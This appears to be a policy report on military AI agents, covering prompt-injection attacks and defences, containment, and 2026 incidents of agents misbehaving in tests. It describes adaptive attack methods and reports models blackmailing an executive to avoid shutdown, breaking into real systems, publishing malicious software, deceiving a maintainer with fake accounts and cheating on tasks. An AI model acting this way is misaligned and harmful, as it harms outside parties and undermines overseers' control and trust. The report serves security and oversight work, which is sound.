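Faster planning helps only until something else becomes the slowest step. Suppose a brigade needs 12 hours to plan a move and 12 to drive there. Agents that cut the planning to one hour reduce the total from 24 hours to 13. Cutting it further to one second saves only one more hour, which officers might better spend checking the plan. This limit doesn't apply to cyber defence or missile interception, where no troops have to move and seconds can decide the outcome, so the case for letting agents act is strongest there.

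Speed also helps only if the decisions are sound. Jensen and colleagues open their article with an imagined AI agent that notices iron, copper and coal prices moving as they did before Japan attacked Port Arthur in 1904. An intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but within minutes a planning agent still alerts human planners and prompts other AI systems to begin national countermeasures. The scene is meant to show the promise of agents, but a resemblance to price movements before one war is weak evidence that another is coming. If the other side has similar agents, they might detect the countermeasures and interpret them as preparations for an attack. The CSIS study itself cites the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis as a reason to value human judgement early in a blockade.

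A country therefore does not always need to hurry because its opponent does. If China gave poorly tested agents authority over its forces, the United States could try to hijack or deceive them, and Chinese officers would have little time to notice. But the agents might be right often enough for China to win before anyone found their flaws. Neither side publishes the error rates that would show which is more likely.

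The claim that the first mover gains a lasting lead is also doubtful for the models themselves, because a newer model may be available within months. Trained officers, well-organised data and experience of how agents fail take longer to acquire. The time they take is a good reason to start experiments such as Nichols's pilots now, but a much weaker reason to remove checks on what agents may do.

Moving too fast can delay adoption. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre recalls that the Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After the second shootdown, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. He blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, and thinks ethical concerns have little to do with it.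 Mahmood blames justified fears about security. If Scharre is right, tolerating "imperfect alignment" would do little to speed adoption, and it would give cautious agencies another reason to wait if Mahmood is right.

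## Can hostile instructions be blocked, or only their damage limited?

If developers can prevent prompt injection, security staff can test an agent, approve it and let it do sensitive work. If developers cannot prevent it, good test scores do not justify wide access, because an agent's safety depends on what an enemy could reach by hijacking it. The Pentagon has to decide which assumption to act on as it extends frontier models to its secret and top secret networks.

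The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that defenders may only ever be able to reduce the likelihood or impact of prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026). OpenAI said the same month that the problem might never be fully solved. But The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test in which every attack on a 2026 model failed. Much of the difference between such results comes from how hard the attackers tried.

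### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 published defences a harder test, mainly using adaptive attacks. In these, a program writes a hostile text, tries it against the defence, measures how close it came to working, revises it and repeats the cycle. Most of the defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but in this test most failed more than 90% of the time.

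| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% for both versions |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2% |
| Filtering | A separate model screens text for hidden instructions | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
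| Hidden check | MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same action anyway | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how the check worked |

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios used to compare the participants with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

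These attackers had advantages that an enemy might lack. They could use a lot of computing power, and when attacking filters, they saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Two of the 12 defences were also meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, which is a different problem. The study shows that the reported near-zero attack success rates were misleading, but it does not estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed.

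The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, had found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the agent's tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems that the testers had not used to develop them, so an enemy may not need detailed knowledge of a system to attack it.

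### How well current models resist

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

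CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model was successfully attacked at least once. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, and those same attacks then succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. An enemy who finds an attack that works on the strongest model may therefore be able to use it against many others. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

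Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are the best evidence that blocking can work. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, the success rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15 attempts, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% over 15 attempts. In a separate test with a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder explains that one safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions and the other blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to beat both.

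A perfect score on 129 scenarios doesn't rule out failures. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a system that failed 2% of the time would still pass all of them about 7% of the time (0.98^129). The result also applies only to Anthropic's own products with the safeguards turned on, so an armed force that put the model inside different software would have to build and test its own safeguards. The Pentagon is also poorly placed to benefit, because it still designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

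Tests with more persistent attackers give much worse results. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise each attack, for up to 64 attempts in total, the rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. On more than a quarter of the tasks, attacks succeeded against all seven agents.

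*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that all 900 adaptive attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 failed, which seems to contradict this. But the program that revised the attacks ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, so they may have failed only because the attacker was weak. The tasks were also different.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent working on a user's task reads a planted instruction to do something unrelated, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Together they had up to 320 tries at each scenario.

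Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack in the first 150 tries when the attackers ran on any of three weaker Gemini models. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it withstood them in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood attacks in only 10% of scenarios, and three leading Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in 1% each.

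Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protective software that normally surrounds Gemini. They also chose harmless planted actions, which a model could not refuse as dangerous, to measure whether it keeps to its user's instructions. They point out that an attacker can assemble a harmful act from harmless steps. A smaller test kept the protective software on and used more conventional attack goals. In that test, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with about 25 tries at each.

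The open-weight results matter for officers such as Nichols, who want units to run models that no vendor can withdraw or alter. On this evidence, a determined enemy can hijack such a model almost at will unless the unit adds its own defences. Retraining can help, but training on more attacks does not necessarily make a model safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. At worst, attackers hijacked the first copy on 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second on 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly reworded a few tricks. When they rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check that each action served the user's request, persistent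 attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the same tasks.

Developers can therefore block most known attacks and make new ones harder to develop, but they cannot yet promise that an agent will resist an enemy with a strong model and time to practise. A foreign intelligence service is likely to have both, so developers' assurances are too weak to justify approving an agent with wide access to secrets.

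### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Even a low success rate per document can make a hijacking nearly certain if an agent reads enough hostile documents. If each document independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 - 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, including the 0.2% that Anthropic reported for a single attempt on Opus 5.

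| Success rate per hostile document | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Only hostile documents count toward the risk. If an agent reads 1,000 reports and one is hostile, a 1% attack success rate gives a 1% risk. To use the formula, a unit therefore needs to estimate how often an enemy can get text in front of its agent. An agent that reads only the unit's own fuel records may almost never encounter hostile text, while one that searches the open web could encounter it every day.

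The independence assumption often makes the risk look too high. If an enemy sends 1,000 copies of a text that the model always ignores, the last copy is no more likely to work than the first. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it controlled a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached almost exactly 100%. Some tasks also give an attacker few openings. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a unit needs figures for the job its own agent will do.

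Attackers who learn can push the risk the other way. In the DeepMind test, Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 of 100 scenarios in the first 150 tries. If the odds had stayed the same, it would have lost about 13 more in the remaining 170, but it lost 21. Those attackers could see the outcome of each attempt. An enemy who sends a report to a headquarters may never find out what the agent did with it, and his failures may alert the defenders. He can partly get around this by rehearsing on a copy of the model. If he finds a text that works reliably, he can send it to every headquarters that uses the same model.

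A resistant model is still worth having, since it makes hijackings rarer and harder for the enemy to carry out. But a unit that expects to face hundreds of hostile documents should plan for at least one to succeed.

### Containing a hijacked agent

The brigade's morning-summary agent reads outside reports and can open readiness files and send email. To steal the readiness figures, an enemy has to get hostile text to the agent, and the model has to follow it. The agent then has to open the right file and send its contents somewhere the enemy can read them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend measures that interrupt the attack at several of these steps.

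An approved list of tools and data sources makes the first step of an attack harder. The agent may call only the version of the translation tool that the staff has checked, and may read reports only from named senders. This blocks a stranger's web page, but not a hostile instruction in a report sent from an approved contractor's email account that the enemy controls. Somebody also has to keep the list current. If an allied unit joins the operation on a Sunday, when that person is off duty, the agent will ignore the unit's reports until it is added to the list.

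Least privilege limits what the agent can open and where it can send information. If the summary needs one table of readiness figures, the agent can read that table and nothing else on the drive. It can email only the people who receive the summary, so an instruction to include the figures in a reply to a contractor fails even if the model tries to follow it. Someone has to work out what each task needs, though, and will sometimes get it wrong. The logistics agent that filled a gap with an older vehicle report could not have done so if its builder had given it access only to the latest report.

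Giving each agent a separate identity makes such limits possible. An agent that works under an intelligence officer's login can open everything the officer can. The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a register, and want systems to refuse unlisted agents. An enemy who hijacks the summary agent then gets only that agent's access, and security staff can cancel its keys without locking the officer out. But issuing keys to every agent on GenAI.mil, and cancelling them for agents no longer in use, would be a large administrative job.

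Permissions can also expire. The brigade could give its agent access to the readiness table for ten minutes each morning, while it writes the summary, and have separate software check every request during that time. If the agent reads a hostile report at noon, it can no longer open the table. The same report would still work during those ten minutes, because the software checks whether the agent has permission to open the table and cannot detect that an enemy prompted the request. If an enemy jams the connection to the checking software, the agent has to stop or carry on unchecked.

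Running the agent on a part of the network that connects to the shared drive and the headquarters' internal mail, but not to outside addresses, would stop it from sending information out. A person or another agent would then have to acknowledge contractors' messages. The agencies suggest dividing such work between agents that read and agents that act. One agent could read the outside reports without access to anything sensitive, and fill in a form with places, times and numbers. A second agent with access to the readiness table would see only the form, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. The form would also leave out anything it has no box for, such as a contractor's remark that local drivers are afraid of the northern road.

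A design called CaMeL uses a similar division. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data came from before it allows an action. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL with two older models. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 45% to 5%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 70% to 32.5%. With a Llama model, successful attacks fell from 25% to 2.5% and completed tasks from 35% to 25%. The drop in completed tasks may be smaller with newer models, but a headquarters would want that measured before relying on such an agent.

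If logs record what an agent read as well as what it did, they help people notice an attack sooner, but they do not stop it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to their logs, which would have prevented the deletion in the agencies' example of the update agent. Someone also has to review detailed logs, and they become a target because they collect sensitive material in one place.

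Rollback, which returns files or the agent itself to an earlier state, protects much better against sabotage than against theft. If a hostile instruction has entered the agent's memory, restoring a copy from before it arrived removes the instruction, along with everything useful the agent has stored since. Rollback cannot make a readiness table secret again once the enemy has read it.

Rapid shutdown limits how much a hijacked agent can do after someone detects the hijacking. The agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. But an agent that suddenly opens many more files may be under enemy control, or it may be responding to the start of an offensive. In the second case, a shutdown would remove the agent when the staff needed it most.

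An enemy might also cause a stoppage on purpose. The security firm Tracebit planted text in a simulated company network to trigger models' safety rules, then set AI agents to break in. Help Net Security reports that the agents completed at least one of ten attack paths in 91% of runs without the text and in 15% of runs with it. Tracebit used the method for defence, against agents doing something their safety rules forbid, so a staff agent doing legitimate work might be harder to stop. Still, a unit that depends on an agent should know how to produce the morning summary without it.

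### What security practitioners recommend

MeriTalk reports that industry speakers made similar recommendations at a zero trust conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 2 December 2026. Gary Barlet of Illumio said agencies should restrict agents' access at the network level by allowing connections to specific data sources and blocking everything else. Nitin Pillai of Appgate wanted each agent to have its own identity and audit trail, and each request to be assessed for risk. John Sahlin of GDIT argued for "zero persistent anything", meaning that agents would receive permissions for a task and lose them afterwards.

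All three speakers work for companies with a commercial interest in the advice. Illumio divides networks into protected segments, Appgate controls access to networks, and GDIT, which hosted the event, is a large federal technology contractor. Pillai said security staff may be too slow to stop a hijacked agent by hand, and Appgate is developing an automated kill switch. He also acknowledged that organisations might keep people in charge of shutting down critical systems because of false alarms. The advice is more credible than the speakers' interests suggest, because the six government agencies, which have no products to sell, had recommended much the same things in May.

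Barlet also warned against relying on instructions to the AI as a guardrail, and some evidence supports him. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often a small open-weight model obeyed planted instructions, then estimated the chance that an attack would succeed within ten attempts. Adding a warning to the model's prompt reduced that chance from 99.8% to 99.5%. A larger model would probably do better with the same warning. But a rule enforced by separate software, such as a block on outside email, still applies when the model ignores its instructions.

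Dotterrer and colleagues point out that one person with little infrastructure can deploy automated attacks, while automated defence requires an organisation to integrate systems, test them and coordinate its staff. Containment is also harder for the defender, because the enemy needs only one report to get through, while the brigade needs someone to maintain the register, the lists and the permissions every day. A small unit may therefore be better off with fewer agents that it can contain properly.

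### When the agent does its permitted job wrongly

Containment stops an agent from acting outside its task, but it cannot guarantee that the agent does the task correctly, and a wrong result may be all an enemy needs. For example, the agent can follow a hidden instruction to leave a damaged bridge out of the brigade's summary without opening any forbidden file or sending any forbidden message.

Current models are more vulnerable to attacks that corrupt what they write than to attacks that make them leak data or change something in an application. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that produce compliance documents from source material containing hidden instructions. Attempts to make Claude Sonnet 5 leak data succeeded in 2% of trials, while attempts to make it falsify the document succeeded in 45%. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 40% and 100%. *BrowseSafe++* found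 a similar gap for web agents. Persistent attackers succeeded in 41% of the tasks where they tried to corrupt Sonnet 5's answer, but in only 8% of the tasks where they tried to make it change something in an application.

Some filters can make matters worse because they discard any document they flag, along with the information the agent needed from it. Under one attack, an agent behind a filter called PromptGuard completed only 16% of its users' tasks, according to Help Net Security. An enemy who wanted to hide the damaged bridge could add an obviously hostile line to the report that mentions it. The filter would correctly flag the report as an attack and discard it, and the commander would send the convoy towards the bridge.

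The brigade can reduce this danger by having ordinary software list every report that the filter discarded or the summary does not cite. An officer would then read those reports in full, along with a random sample of the rest to check that the summary represents them accurately. This would use up some of the time that the agent saves.

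## Do agents misuse their access outside staged tests, and would vetting reveal it?

An agent that no enemy has hijacked may still misuse the access it needs for its work. Until the summer of 2026, the best-known evidence of this was an experiment set in a fictional company. Since then, several organisations have disclosed that AI agents broke into real computer systems, or tried to. The agents did this during security tests, and they attacked people and companies that had no part in those tests.

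### The blackmail experiment of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the messages that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. As Graves recounts, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Most of them used blackmail at least some of the time, and in other scenarios models leaked confidential information.

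Critics objected that the researchers had engineered this result. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, says they closed off the harmless options. If a model tried to email the chief executive, they added a line saying that he was on a plane. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said it was easy to steer models towards results that grab headlines. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, complained that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Lynch defended the experiment by saying he wanted to teach people about the risks with as shocking a demonstration as possible. It did that, but it doesn't show how often an agent in a headquarters would do the same.

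According to Graves, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero. The company attributes the earlier behaviour to training on decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off, so the scenario may have prompted Claude to complete a familiar story. But developers knew the scenario well by 2026, and a low score on it is therefore weak evidence of how models would behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

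### Break-ins at real organisations

Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can hack. They hide a piece of data, the flag, in a simulated network and ask an agent to break in and retrieve it. They usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, so that they can measure its full ability.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports a similar case at Meta. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another from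 the institute's own tests in late July.

| Tester and model | How the agent reached the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Configuration mistake | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Configuration mistake | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
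| Anthropic, unreleased research model | Configuration mistake | Broke into unrelated systems after its target shut down, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Configuration mistake | Published malicious software and used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
| AISI, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | AISI allowed access so that agents could download tools | Tried to insert malicious code into a public software project |
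| OpenAI, several models | Exploited a previously unknown software flaw | Accessed internal data and credentials at Hugging Face |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Mistake by an outside testing company | Exploited a flaw in a real website and altered its database |

Google has disclosed incidents too, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together cases with different causes, though he thought all of them involved agents that nobody was monitoring.

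These cases are hard to turn into a rate. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. Anthropic found only seven such runs in a search of about 481 million records, but its first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them. AISI's figure comes from a difficult hacking task with the safeguards off, while most of Anthropic's records come from agents that had no opportunity to misbehave in this way. Neither figure gives the odds that an agent writing fuel estimates would misuse its access.

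### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Anthropic is most concerned about the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. A document in the simulated network had instructions for employees to install a package that did not exist from PyPI, the public store for Python software. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account and spent much of the run trying to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked the login details that the model used to enter the security company's database.

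Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company changed its assessment in September after replaying parts of the run under different conditions.

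Anthropic showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the attack, and in some replays added signs that the internet was real. The added signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. It gave up the plan only when a line of text stated that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

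In AISI's test, Mythos 5 found that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and mistook somebody's project there for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

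AISI later replayed this attack in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers stopped the model as it was about to submit the code and edited its summary of its own work, making up to 16 changes to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 changes, the model attacked in every replay, even though it usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would do harm.

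Anthropic's own replays of the same incident gave a somewhat more hopeful result. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an explicit warning in the model's notes before the attack began cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic's result most likely differs from AISI's because AISI made its changes when the model had already planned the attack and was about to carry it out.

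Reminders of the rules also lost their effect quickly. In the PyPI case, Anthropic inserted a message telling the model not to touch any system that its task did not name. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. A headquarters agent may take hundreds of steps after reading its standing instructions. Those instructions might remain effective for longer than a message inserted halfway through, but a unit should test that on tasks as long as its real ones.

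### Reckless agents and disloyal ones

An agent is reckless if it pursues its user's task by means the user would forbid, and disloyal if it pursues some other aim at the user's expense. Claude's threat against Kyle looks like disloyalty, because the model was protecting itself from the company it worked for, but the incidents of 2026 look like recklessness. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to evade oversight. AISI likewise concluded that Mythos 5 was trying to solve the challenge.

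The AISI case is the more troubling of Mythos 5's two attacks because the model deceived people. Anthropic described its conduct as severe dishonesty of a kind that no internal test had revealed, according to Infobae. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. But the model lied to outsiders who stood in the way of its getting the flag, rather than deceiving AISI to serve an aim of its own.

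The new evidence therefore supports the weaker version of the argument that agents are insiders. They sometimes use their access in ways their organisation never authorised, without any enemy involved, and this can harm real people. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that agents hide goals of their own. Pistillo and colleagues also mention press reports of odd behaviour in ordinary use, but only as occasional examples.

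Recklessness is easy to mistake for good work. Suppose the logistics agent needs a vehicle report that its permissions do not cover. It finds a sergeant's password in an old email, logs in and copies the figures. The fuel estimate is accurate and on time, so the officer has no reason to complain and may well ask the agent to do more. A counterintelligence officer looking for signs of a hidden loyalty would find none, because the agent used the password to help the officer it works for.

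Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is more reassuring for staff who use agents to draft award submissions than for military cyber units, whose agents may have orders to break into networks and may run without the usual safeguards against hacking. Such an agent could repeat Opus 4.7's mistake in a real operation by wrongly concluding that a neighbouring civilian system belongs to the target.

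Many of the incidents began when an agent could not complete its task by the intended route. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Anthropic's research model looked for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. When Anthropic replayed that run with a command for ending the task and explaining why, the model gave up within four turns every time. The brigade could give its agents a similar command and tell its officers to accept "I could not finish this" as an answer. It may also help to state clearly what agents are authorized to do. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted, and it attacked much less often in replays that contained clues that it lacked permission.

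### Cheating and the reach of alignment training

An agent cheats when it gets the result its user asked for in a way the task's rules forbid. AISI measured how often models tried to cheat in its cyber tests. Every model it examined sometimes tried, and the rate showed no clear trend as capability rose. AISI thinks much of the difference between models comes from the details of their training, including alignment training. An armed force therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will cheat less, and would have to measure each model it considers.

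Training can improve a model's conduct, but developers do not know how far the improvement will carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is quite a different task. Training it directly on cases similar to the test also improved its score, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Graves takes this as support for the view that an institution has to shape judgement, not just give instructions.

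The incidents are less encouraging. Mythos 5 was a recent model with alignment training, and when asked, it could often say that an attack would be harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this without knowing more about how Anthropic trained it.

Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A rate of 30% is still far too high for an agent with access to other people's systems. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training made biased reasoning less common on a held-out test. But a developer that has studied an incident closely will probably fix the specific behavior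 involved before the general habit behind it.

### What vetting would have caught

Graves would give the job of vetting agents to an officer who works for the agency rather than the vendor, has a background in counterintelligence and knows enough about AI to understand a technical audit. This officer would ask which agents accessed which data, whether they behaved differently when the stakes were high, and whether an agent's visible answer matched its internal activity.

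Interviewing the agent would be a poor way to start vetting it. If an investigator had asked Mythos 5 whether it should attack a real volunteer's software project, it would very likely have said no. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial tests in the setting where the agent will work, which would show how it behaves. For the brigade's summary agent, testers could take the shared drive offline, leave somebody's password in a file, set a deadline, and see whether the agent reported the problem or used the password.

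Tests of this kind could have exposed Mythos 5, but only if somebody had thought of the right situation. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never set a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a real network with signs of a simulated one and had no solution within the rules. Rare misbehavior also takes many trials to find. An agent that misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did at AISI, has about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent trials (1 - 0.79^10). If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it in 1,000 trials is only 63%. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company has published little about how much difference this makes.

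Realistic tests can be dangerous themselves, since all of these attacks happened during tests. A test that more closely resembles the agent's real work may also give it access to more real systems. Meta now requires independent confirmation that a test environment is isolated, and AISI is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Without such precautions, an armed force that tested its agents on a live headquarters network could cause the leak it was trying to prevent.

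Graves also wants agencies to re-examine agents periodically, because staff with clearances do not stay trustworthy forever and models may not either. A yearly review would not have stopped any of Anthropic's incidents, because each run lasted only about 10 to 34 hours. The review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure was much more effective. Anthropic began searching its records two days after the disclosure and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Graves says a re-examination should cover newly discovered failures. The review should cover an agent's permissions as well as its model. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable.

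Records of an agent's work would not have prevented the break-ins, but without such records Anthropic might never have discovered them. The two affected organisations that it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic still missed the fourth incident in its first search, of about 141,000 runs, because it overlooked a set of records. An intelligence agency would also need what Graves describes as a list of the products that each agent helped to shape. The log of the brigade's agent might show that it opened 40 reports and sent a summary. To judge the agent's influence, an investigator would also need to know which reports the agent left out, who read the summary and what they then decided.

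Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies an agent from access, with procedures for containing it, withdrawing its permissions and holding a formal review. This is the proposal most likely to have cut the incidents short, provided someone was monitoring the agents. Opening an account under a false name or using a stolen password would be obvious grounds for withdrawing access. AISI's security staff caught Mythos 5 because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic tested them on it after it already knew what had happened.

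The grounds for withdrawing an agent should be its actions, because its explanation of them may be wrong. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack because it concluded from the reasoning that the network was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The rules also need thresholds, since AISI's results suggest that no model would qualify if a single attempt to cheat were disqualifying. An agency could set a maximum rate for minor violations and treat a single serious one, such as deceiving a person to gain access, as disqualifying. It would then have to decide whether to withdraw one agent or every agent that runs on the same model. Mythos 5's faults lay in the model, so withdrawing one agent would have left the others just as likely to misbehave.

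After a failure, an agency assesses the damage by working out what was affected. In the PyPI case, Anthropic could count the systems that had installed the package and notify their owners. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Damage to somebody's judgement is harder to assess. Graves asks what officials would do if they discovered after six months that an agent had distorted a stream of analysis. They would need to know which conclusions to reopen, and which decisions and foreign partners had relied on them.

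Suppose the brigade learns that its agent has been neglecting contractors' reports for six months, leaving about 180 morning summaries to check. Staff could have a corrected agent rewrite each summary from the original reports, then compare the two versions, starting with summaries that influenced decisions still in force, such as the choice of a supply route. This check isn't possible for a human spy like Philby, because no agency could rerun his career with an honest officer in his place. It works for the agent only if the brigade has kept the original reports and knows which version of the agent wrote each summary. If the convoy has already taken the northern road, a corrected summary can only help staff understand what went wrong.

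## Do officers trust machines too much or too little, and does training help?

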